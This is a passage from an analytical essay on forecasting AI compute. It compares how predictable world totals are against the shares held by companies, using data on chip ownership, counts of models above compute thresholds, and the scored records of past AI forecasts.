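A short calculation shows how much the errors for individual holders should cancel in the total. Suppose a forecaster's percentage errors for the holders average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. If holder i has a share wᵢ of the total, the percentage error in the total is the average of the holders' errors, weighted by their shares.

The errors may also be related to each other. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors for any two holders. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. Squaring the weighted average and taking its expected value gives

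(typical error in the total)² = σ² × (sum of all wᵢ²) + ρσ² × (sum of all wᵢwⱼ for different holders)

Call the sum of the squared shares H. The shares add up to 1, so the square of their sum is also 1. That square consists of H plus all the products of different holders' shares, so these products must add up to 1 − H. Substituting this and taking the square root gives

typical error in the total = σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)

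H measures how concentrated the holdings are, and is 1 if one holder has everything and 0.1 if ten holders have equal shares. When errors are unrelated, the error in the total is σ√H, so with ten equal holders it is about a third of the error in a typical part. When the correlation is positive, the error in the total can't fall below σ√ρ, however many holders there are.

India and China each have a little over a sixth of the world's people. Their squared shares add up to about 0.06, and all other countries add about 0.01, so H is about 0.07. For AI chips, Epoch AI gives Google a share of about a quarter, Meta about 11 per cent, and the five largest hyperscalers together 71 per cent. If the other three hyperscalers have equal shares, H is about 0.12. An unequal split would make it somewhat higher.

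Now suppose that forecasts for individual holders are typically 10 per cent out:

| | H | Error in the total if ρ = 0 | Error in the total if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, by population | 0.07 | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| Owners of AI chips | 0.12 | 3.5% | 6.2% |

Having only a few large owners makes forecasts of the total less accurate, but a moderate correlation matters much more. At ρ = 0.3, it makes almost no difference whether the total consists of some 200 countries or a few chip owners.

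A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for long population projections. In IHME's figures for 2100, the five countries' ranges extend on average about 47 per cent either side of the middle, and the world's range extends 28 per cent. Putting these into the formula gives a correlation of roughly 0.3. The estimate is rough because the ranges are lopsided and the formula assumes that σ is the same for every country. That assumption also fails for past projections, where the largest countries had much smaller errors than the average country. This is one reason why the world total's error was even smaller than the formula predicts for unrelated errors.

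When a few holders are very large, a mistake about one of them can noticeably change the total. If a forecast for Google is 40 per cent too high and all the others are right, the world total is 10 per cent too high. The economist Xavier Gabaix made a similar point about national economies in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2011). If a million equal firms each fluctuated independently by 10 per cent, their total output would fluctuate by only 0.01 per cent. But real firms are very unequal, and Gabaix found that events specific to the 100 largest US firms seemed to explain about a third of the variation in the country's output growth.

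AI companies' fortunes are also connected. If OpenAI's revenue disappointed, the companies that rent compute to it, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, might all order fewer chips than forecasters expected. A general loss of enthusiasm for AI would affect all of them.

Estimates of companies' present holdings already contain a shared error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that its figures depend on the total number of Nvidia chips and on each company's share of them. Suppose Nvidia chips total between 8 and 12 million H100-equivalents, and one company certainly has 30 per cent of them and another 25 per cent. The first company then has between 2.4 and 3.6 million and the second between 2 and 3 million. The ranges overlap, but the first company is ahead whatever the total is, so the ranking is certain even though the total is not. This is the opposite of what the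 population comparison suggests.

The defender can reply with the same formula, because ρ can be negative. If factories are producing all they can, one company's unexpected gain is another's loss. With five equal companies and a fixed total, the average correlation between errors is −0.25, and the formula gives an error of exactly zero for the total.

There is some evidence that supply is tight. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold.

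### A trend at the frontier is not a total

Many of the best-known figures for AI growth describe leading companies, and it is easy to mistake them for figures about the world. The two are related by a simple equation:

a company's compute = world compute × the company's share

A company's compute can therefore grow faster than the world's only while the company's share is rising. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. The world stock grew about threefold in 2025. A forecaster who mistook OpenAI's growth rate for the world's and extended it for five years would expect the world stock to grow 1,024-fold, rather than the 243-fold implied by threefold growth a year.

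Epoch AI's illustration of two leading companies, which start with 20 per cent of the world's compute, shows how long such a difference can last. Each year their compute quadruples and the world's triples, so their share rises by a third:

| Years from the start | World compute | The two companies' compute | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% |
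| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% |
| 6 | 72,900 | 81,920 | 112% |

The last row is impossible because the companies would run out of other people's compute after about five and a half years. The starting share is realistic, since Epoch AI puts OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15 to 20 per cent of working compute at the end of 2025. A larger leading group that started with 40 per cent would reach the limit in a little over three years. In practice, growth would probably slow earlier, because cloud companies have already promised much of their compute to other customers under long contracts.

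After that, the leading companies could keep quadrupling their compute only if the world's compute quadrupled too. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending on AI would then have to more than double every year, even though chips keep delivering more compute per dollar. By its figures, new compute in 2025 was 2.7 times that of the year before, while the hyperscalers' capital spending rose by about 70 per cent, so each dollar seems to have bought about 1.6 times as much compute. If that improvement continued, spending would have to grow about 2.5-fold each year for compute to quadruple.

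Spending of this kind is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. Doubling it every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop if spending levels off, because the stock of chips could still grow for years and the chips would keep improving.

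Revenue can't grow at recent rates indefinitely either. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. If it tripled every year from there, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye use this calculation to show that growth must slow within a few years unless AI transforms the economy. They don't consider it a reasonable forecast.

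A defender of the split would take all this as a reason to forecast totals and shares separately, since extending OpenAI's growth to the whole world confuses the two. A forecast of the total also sets a limit that no company's forecast can exceed. Adding companies together removes the effect of one overtaking another. Anthropic's annual revenue grew ninefold in 2025 as it caught up with OpenAI, while their combined revenue grew between four- and fivefold. The same may be happening with compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

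The two forecasts depend on each other even when they are made separately. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could increase world compute production as they grow. If so, forecasting the total requires forecasting how well these two companies will do, and errors in the two forecasts would tend to be in the same direction. If a forecaster puts both the world total and a company's share 20 per cent too low, the forecast of the company's compute will be 36 per cent too low.

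Fast growth makes even the total hard to forecast a short time ahead. Based on the growth in spending, Epoch AI expects the world's AI computing capacity to roughly double or triple each year. After two years, it would be four to nine times today's level. The world's population grows by less than 1 per cent a year, so a forecaster who assumed no growth at all would be off by less than 2 per cent after two years.

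## The case that holdings have predictable features

The inequality of holdings and the staying power of large holders may both be easier to forecast than the exact ranking, although the case for the split treats who holds compute as the unpredictable half of the problem. A forecaster who can't name the future leader may still know roughly how large the leader's share will be, or that today's leader will probably be near the top in two years. The longest records of both features come from cities.

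### Stable sizes, changing cities

When researchers rank a country's cities by population, the sizes often follow a simple rule. The second city has about half as many people as the first, the third about a third as many, and so on. This is Zipf's law, and CEA, a French research agency, dates its first description for cities to 1913. Here are the four largest US cities in the censuses of 1900 and 2020, in millions of people, with the sizes that the law implies from New York's population:

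| Rank | Largest cities in 1900 | Actual | Zipf's law | Largest cities in 2020 | Actual | Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York | 3.4 | – | New York | 8.8 | – |
| 2 | Chicago | 1.7 | 1.7 | Los Angeles | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 3 | Philadelphia | 1.3 | 1.1 | Chicago | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 4 | St Louis | 0.6 | 0.9 | Houston | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Apart from St Louis, the law fits both years fairly well, but half the cities on the list changed. A forecaster in 1900 who somehow knew how big New York would become could have used the law to predict that the second-largest city of 2020 would have 4.4 million people, which is only 13 per cent too high. The forecaster would almost certainly have named the wrong city, though, because Los Angeles, which ranked second in 2020, had about 100,000 people in 1900 and was not among the 30 largest.

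"Rank clocks", a 2006 paper in Nature by Michael Batty of University College London, charts how cities' ranks by size change over time. A rank clock is a circular chart on which time runs clockwise. Each city is a line whose distance from the centre shows its rank, with the largest city at the centre, so a city that falls in rank spirals outwards. Batty drew clocks for US cities from 1790 to 2000, British cities from 1901 to 2001 and the world's cities from 430 BCE to 2000. Digital Urban (2010), a blog post on this work, reports that the overall pattern of city sizes stayed fairly regular while the ranks of individual cities were much more volatile.

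According to the journal's summary, quoted in Digital Urban (2007), cities and civilisations rise and fall "many times and on many scales". Batty took this as evidence against any universal law of city sizes. Firm sizes show regularities similar to those in city sizes, but a forecaster can't simply assume that Zipf's law will hold for companies that own AI chips.

Some holders keep their rank for a long time. New York has been the largest US city in every census since 1790, and by 1900 it was twice the size of the second-largest, so a rival would have needed decades of faster growth to catch up. Large countries' shares of the world's population also change slowly. China and India's combined share has fallen only from 38 per cent in 1995 to about 35 per cent now. Few demographers were surprised when India overtook China, because India's population had been growing faster for decades.

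### Five companies own most of the compute

The record for AI compute covers less than two years. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63 per cent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025. It starts the series in 2024 because it has no figures for Google's own chips before 2023, and estimates based on less than a year of past data were unstable.

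In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and that almost 4 million of these came from its own TPUs. Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent of the total, less than any one of the top US hyperscalers, and their share had been falling. The Chinese figure excluded chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI added to its estimates later that month.

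Forecasters have much better evidence for the group's total share than for the shares or ranking of its members. Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI compute, regularly tells investors how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half. It doesn't break this down by company, so Epoch AI takes outside analysts' estimates and adjusts them to fit Nvidia's statements and each company's capital spending. Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, for example, both estimated that Microsoft bought about twice as much from Nvidia in 2024 as Meta did. Epoch AI has so little evidence to distinguish Amazon's purchases from Google's that it gives them equal shares of Nvidia's sales, about 9 per cent each in 2025.

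Epoch AI has revised even the group's share. When it first published the trend, the five companies had gone from about 60 per cent to about two-thirds. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had double-counted some of Oracle's chips by also including them in the category for other owners, which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. If the five companies owned 14.2 million, their share would be 68 per cent with a world total of 21 million and 71 per cent with a total of 20 million, so such an error could explain most of the difference between the two versions. The share rises by seven or eight percentage points in both versions, so the trend is less sensitive to the error than the level.

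### Who used the most compute in 2025

The list of owners leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute. Epoch AI therefore estimates separately how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate, millions of H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
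| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

These developers are much closer in size than the largest cities are. If they followed Zipf's law, the second would have half as much compute as the first, or 0.87 million H100-equivalents. DeepMind's median is 1.58 million, so a modest error in the estimate for either OpenAI or DeepMind is enough to change which one ranks first. A rough calculation that treats the errors as unrelated and each range as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives OpenAI about a 60 per cent chance of having been ahead of DeepMind and about a 90 per cent chance of having been ahead of Anthropic.

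The ranking is still unclear even though the date has passed, because the companies have not published enough for outsiders to settle it. The 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed could mean the computing equipment alone or the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI puts a 90 per cent chance on the equipment alone. If OpenAI meant the whole site, it had only a little over a million H100-equivalents, and DeepMind was probably ahead. A separate estimate, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which supports the equipment-only reading.

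Estimates of a lab's compute also depend on which uses are counted as the lab's. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and counting that compute as OpenAI's could raise the estimate for OpenAI by up to about 25 per cent, more than twice the gap between OpenAI and DeepMind. According to Epoch AI, Google's cloud business takes about half of the company's machine-learning compute, but it also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Nobody outside Google knows how it divides the chips, and even Google would have to decide which uses to count as DeepMind's.

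Anthropic's figure comes partly from a memo to investors by OpenAI, its main competitor. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI offers several explanations, including cheaper chips and growth that came late in the year. The memo could also be wrong, since OpenAI had a commercial interest in the comparison, and Epoch AI allows for a larger error.

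Despite this uncertainty, the ranking has some structure. OpenAI was probably ahead of Anthropic at the end of both 2024 and 2025. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) was probably fifth, and its range is narrow because most of its chips were in two well-documented data centres. Forecasting that these five would still be among the largest users a year later would have been much safer than forecasting their order.

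By November 2026, Epoch AI had not updated these estimates since publishing them on 9 September. Newer spending figures suggest that the order may change. By the median estimates, Anthropic had 54 per cent as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2024 and 68 per cent a year later. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. If Anthropic's spending keeps growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, Anthropic's spending will overtake OpenAI's in about a year. A forecaster who assumed that the current order would persist would name OpenAI as the larger spender at the end of 2027, while one who extended the trends would name Anthropic.

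### Forecasting the number of models without naming their developers

Some forecasts count models without naming who will develop them. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US export rule that the government abandoned in May 2025 used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. To plan for such rules, a regulator needs to know how many models will pass the threshold. Two groups published forecasts of this number within weeks of each other in 2025.

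Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, begin with a total and divide it up:

1. They project the compute used for all AI work. Training data from 2017 to 2023 suggest growth of 6.3-fold a year and an existing forecast has 3.4-fold. They give the second figure three times as much weight, which produces 4.1-fold.
2. They assign 40 per cent of the compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028, to training models that developers release.
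3. They assume that the year's largest training run takes between 5 and 50 per cent of this training compute. In past years the share has been as high as 46 per cent, for GPT-3 in 2020, and as low as about 10 per cent, in 2024.
4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes. Models within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90 per cent, models ten to a hundred times smaller than the largest get about 9 per cent, and so on down.
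5. They fill each size band with randomly chosen models until its compute runs out, and count the models above the threshold. They repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times with different assumptions to get a range.

The number of models near the frontier depends on how concentrated training is, not on total compute. Suppose developers use 10²⁷ FLOP in a year to train the models they release, and the largest run takes 15 per cent of it, or 1.5 × 10²⁶. If the models at least a tenth of that size share 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and average 6 × 10²⁵ each, there are 15 of them. If the total doubles and every model keeps its share, each is twice as large and there are still 15. The number of models above a fixed compute threshold depends on both the total and how concentrated training is.

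This is why Kumar and Manning expect a steady 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, but expect the cumulative number above 10²⁵ FLOP to rise from 45 at the end of 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028. The first forecast is steady because they assume the pattern of model sizes will stay the same. The actual yearly counts from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11. These vary a good deal but show no clear trend, and the 90 per cent range for future years, from 6 to 35, covers all four.

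Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead. It multiplies investment in the hardware for that run by the computing speed a dollar buys and by the length of the run, which gives growth in compute of about 4.6-fold a year. It then adjusts the historical spread of model sizes relative to the largest for the number of models expected near the frontier. Finally, it projects the total number of notable models, which has grown by 18 per cent a year, draws that many sizes from the adjusted spread and counts those above the threshold. The calculation does not depend on which company trains which model.

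Epoch AI varies three of these inputs to produce a conservative and an aggressive scenario. The conservative scenario has about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2027 and the aggressive one about 80, compared with a central estimate of about 30. In the first years, the result depends heavily on how many models cluster near the largest one, so this is partly a forecast of concentration. That input hardly matters by 2030, when 10²⁶ FLOP will be an ordinary size.

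### The count since 2025

The two methods gave similar answers for the first two years. Kumar and Manning's ranges cover 90 per cent of their simulations, and Epoch AI's range runs from its conservative to its aggressive scenario:

| Total number of models | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, Kumar and Manning | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) |
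| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, Kumar and Manning | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI | about 10 | about 30 (10–80) |

The best public list, from Epoch AI, has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be, all released by the middle of 2025. Kumar and Manning's forecasting model gave 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, which implies about 34 by mid-2025. This is very close to Epoch's 33, but it is weak evidence because about 30 such models were already known when they published in April.

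The higher threshold would be a harder test, but there is little public data on it. The list has estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP for only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI considers it possible that Claude Opus 4 used as little as half that amount. In a later summary, Epoch AI identifies Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Three models would be at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025 and well short of Epoch AI's 10. But for many other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the list records only that they probably used more than 10²⁵, so some of these may have passed the higher threshold too.

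Developers now publish so little about training that Epoch AI often has to estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. For models whose compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put a model on the wrong side of a compute threshold. The forecasts for the end of 2026 will therefore be hard to check.

Tests on older data are more informative. Epoch AI fitted its method to data up to 2022 and predicted how many new models would pass each of four thresholds in 2024. Its predictions were off by an average of 5 models, or 8.5 when it used data only up to 2019, before large language models such as GPT-3. Kumar and Manning's ranges contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted their method to data from those same years.

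A count of models also depends on which ones are included and whether related ones are counted separately. Epoch AI treats V3 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Epoch also counts only notable models. It estimates that at least 324 models had passed 10²³ FLOP by May 2025, of which only 156 were notable. This restriction matters less near the frontier, because almost every very large model is notable.

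### How far to trust a short record

The hyperscalers' rising share is the clearest trend in who owns AI compute. If their share kept rising at the same rate, the five companies would own all of the world's AI compute in 2032. That is unlikely, so the rise will probably slow, but seven quarters of data isn't enough to predict when.

City populations have followed this pattern. *The rise and fall of cities* examines several countries between 1800 and 2000. In every one, the share of the national population living in the cities that were largest at the start rose, peaked and then steadily fell. An observer during the rise would have had decades of evidence for a trend that later reversed.

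Trends in shares of AI compute could reverse much faster than trends in shares of population, because the stock of compute is growing so quickly. Suppose the stock triples in 2026, as it did in 2025, and the five hyperscalers buy 60 per cent of the new chips. Two-thirds of the stock at the end of the year would be new, so their share would fall from 71 to 64 per cent, undoing almost the whole measured rise in one year. A country's share of the world's population can't fall that quickly without a catastrophe or an enormous migration.

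Nvidia's sales suggest that this may have begun. For most of 2025, four of the five hyperscalers (all but Meta) accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, all five accounted for only slightly more than half, and Nvidia told investors that other customers had led its growth. Google's own chips may have had the opposite effect, since TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. But Google may not own all of them, because its chip supplier Broadcom had planned to start selling TPUs directly to customers such as Anthropic. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's latest figure was for the end of 2025, so it isn't yet clear whether the five companies' share is still rising.

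### When the name matters

Some decisions require knowing only the shape of the distribution. The EU's AI Office can work out how many staff it needs from the number of models above a threshold, whoever trains them. Kumar and Manning also discuss a threshold that moves with the largest model, so that developers would have to report every model within a factor of ten of it. They forecast that this would cover about 15 new models a year, which the regulator could plan for without knowing which companies would lead.

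But even the EU can't entirely ignore which companies are involved. Its rules don't apply to a model that a company releases only in China, so the same worldwide count of models could mean very different workloads for EU regulators. A government deciding whether to restrict chip exports needs a forecast for particular countries, so it gets little help from a forecast that five companies will own about 70 per cent of the chips worldwide.

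Cloud companies have even more reason to care which AI companies hold the most compute. If OpenAI and Anthropic swapped places in the ranking, compute would be just as concentrated among users. But Oracle, one of OpenAI's main suppliers, might have built data centres for a customer that no longer needed them.

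## How well AI totals and AI leaders have been forecast

Forecasters have usually expected too little growth in AI totals, and when they named a leading company, they were wrong about as often as they were right. So far, this record doesn't match the pattern in population forecasting, which would have put forecasters close on totals and much further off on which companies would lead.

Few of the scored forecasts are about a true total, such as the world's AI compute. Most are about trends, such as the price of computing power, or records, such as the best test score. Some of these are still relevant to total compute, because spending and prices determine how much compute the world can buy.

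### Spending, prices and algorithms

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a forecast known as Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated, partly from the computing power of the human brain, how much computation it would take to train an AI capable of transforming the economy, and then estimated when a developer could afford it. The date depended on how fast spending would grow, computing would get cheaper, and better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Cotra's median was around 2050. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version that accounted for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

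In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares both forecasts with Epoch AI's later figures, using a report card that John Crox published in 2025. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computing, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But they expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Multiplying the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency gives the growth in "effective compute":

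| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's later figures | Size of the gap after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | about 4-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold | about 65-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | about 230-fold |

The 2.8 follows from their other two figures. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

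Cotra based the estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. That amount had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. Cotra expected slower progress on broader tasks and used halving times of 2 to 3.5 years (Hadshar, 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*). Even 1.7-fold a year would have been far too low an estimate. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one. Cotra had warned that this part of the forecast had the least work behind it.

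The mistake about algorithms ruined the predicted date, but it is weak evidence on whether totals are easier to forecast than shares, because a company can copy an algorithm without taking it from anyone. The forecasts of spending and prices are more relevant, and they offer some support for the idea that compute is predictable. The support is limited, because an error of less than a third in yearly growth still becomes a fourfold error in five years. Cotra was also forecasting what one developer could afford for one training run, which need not grow at the same rate as the world's compute.

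A forecast could be close on growth and still miss the level. Hadshar found that by 2023 a dollar already bought more computation than Cotra had expected for 2025, even though Cotra had raised that forecast in 2022.

### The largest training run and the world's population

Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked about population and AI in the same tournament. Its *Forecasting Our World in Data* describes 30 questions that opened in 2022, each covering 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Anyone could enter, and Metaculus also recruited nearly 20 people from the most accurate 2 per cent of its forecasters.

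The population forecasts did well. Metaculus' *What will the world population be in the following years?* gives a median forecast of 8.053 billion for 2023, about half a per cent below the result it reports of 8.09 billion.

For AI, the tournament asked about the most computation anyone would use in a single training run. This maximum equals the total compute that developers use for training multiplied by the share that goes into the biggest run. According to Kumar and Manning's figures, that share fell more than fourfold between 2020 and 2024, so a forecaster could have been right about the total but far too high on the maximum.

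The forecasters expected the largest training run to double about every ten months, or grow 2.3-fold a year. Their baseline was Google's Minerva, from mid-2022, which took about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That figure corresponds to one of the results in Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*. Three years of doubling every ten months would have brought the record to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Instead, Grok 4 reached about 5 × 10²⁶ in mid-2025, 15 times as much. Its developer, xAI, did not exist when the tournament began.

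Comparing the two errors directly is unfair, because population barely changes in a year and the largest training run grows several-fold. One remedy is to measure how long the world took to cover the gap between the forecast and the outcome:

years behind = log(outcome ÷ forecast) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

| | World population | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Length of forecast | 1 year | 3 years |
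| Forecast | 8.053 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Outcome | 8.09 billion | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Error | 0.5% too low | 93% too low |
| Actual growth | about 0.9% a year | about 5.7-fold a year |
| Time behind | 6 months | 19 months |

By this measure, both forecasts were behind by about half of the period they covered. The AI forecasters had expected slightly less than half of the actual growth on a logarithmic scale. If they had underestimated population growth by the same proportion, their forecast would have been only about 1.4 per cent too low after three years.

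Both errors came largely from wrong starting figures. At the time of the tournament, the UN's figure for mid-2023 was 8.045 billion, and the median forecast was within 0.1 per cent of it, but the UN later raised its estimate. Metaculus's forecasters had anticipated this, and many named revisions of past data as the biggest uncertainty.

The AI forecasters did not know how large training runs already were, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not announce it until March 2023. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* puts that run at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seven times as large as Minerva's. If the forecasters had known this and kept the same growth rate, they would have expected about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2025, roughly half of the outcome. Not knowing current levels put the AI forecasts off by a factor of seven, compared with half a per cent for the population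 forecasts.

A simple rule would have been more accurate than the AI forecasters. When they made their forecasts, the best evidence suggested that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling about every six months, and Sevilla and Roldán (2024), in *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, later found similar growth for the whole period from 2010 to May 2024. Extending a six-month doubling time from Minerva gives 1.7 × 10²⁶, about a third of the outcome and seven months behind, compared with 19 months for the forecasters. The rule was partly lucky, though, because its starting figure was too low, which offset a growth rate that was too high, much as errors in births and deaths offset each other in population projections. Starting from GPT-4, the rule would have given 1.3 × 10²⁷, more than twice the outcome.

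Assuming no growth at all would have given a population figure for 2023 that was about 1.5 per cent too low. Population forecasters cut that error by about two-thirds, while forecasters of the largest training run cut the equivalent error, measured in time, by about half. The population forecasts were still better, but by much less than the raw percentage errors suggest.

### Forecasters against simple rules

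In another large tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Most individual forecasters again did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

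The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. AI was an exception. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results AI systems went on to achieve on four tests, and experts gave 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance.

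The tournament's superforecasters were further off on training costs. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Hadshar found that developers had already spent more than that on a single run by 2023. Many superforecasters had added a modest amount to current costs. Others used old data on chip prices, so they predicted higher future computing prices than developers were already paying.

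Their longer-term forecasts were also cautious. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* calculates that they implied growth in spending on the largest run of 6 to 11 per cent a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34 to 91 per cent. Cotra instead overestimated the level of spending, forecasting $1 billion by 2025, which was still more than ten times the highest known cost in 2023. Metaculus forecasters did better. In *What will the most expensive AI training run be in the following*, their median for the first date with a result was $128 million, and the outcome was $178 million.

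Forecasters in the tournament greatly overestimated one worldwide total, the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Adding up every company didn't cancel out the error, because forecasters had overestimated the growth of the whole industry. A new industry lacks the slow turnover that makes world population easy to forecast.

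### Test scores and revenue in 2025

At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest ran a survey that was closer to a test of totals. It attracted 421 forecasters, many of them early in careers in AI and expecting rapid progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, their median forecasts for the best scores on five tests were mostly good:

| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
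|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The starting scores for the first three include o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024. Each result is the best score by any developer's model, so forecasters could do well without knowing which developer's model would get it. This partly supports the split, though most of these scores are percentages, which can't be off by a factor of 15.

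Revenue has no such ceiling. Survey respondents forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast, made a year ahead, was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Even people who expected fast progress predicted only about half of this total, which covers just three companies.

Part of the error again came from the starting figure. The survey gave the companies' revenue as $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part of that was from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. If forecasters had applied the growth they predicted to the newer figure, they would have expected about $22 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold from December to December.

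In a rough comparison using the same figures, the total was no easier to forecast than the shares in this case. At the end of 2024 Anthropic had about $0.9 billion of the $6.4 billion, or 14 per cent. Its revenue then grew ninefold, which would have given it about 27 per cent a year later. A forecast of unchanged shares would therefore have put Anthropic's share too low by a factor of 1.9, and the survey's median was too low on the total by the same factor. For OpenAI, the much larger company, the forecast of unchanged shares would have been off by only about a fifth.

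Forecasters who do well one year can still do poorly the next. Cotra came third in the 2025 survey and published new predictions in January 2026. About a month later, Cotra wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the software engineering predictions already seemed "much too conservative".

### Forecasts that name a company

The longest scored record that includes named companies comes from an annual review of the field. The editors of the State of AI Report (2026) end each edition with predictions for the next twelve months and grade them the year after. They have graded 69 so far, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Counting a partial hit as half, that is 57 per cent. In July 2026 they broke down the results for editions up to 2024 by topic. These are the topics most relevant here:

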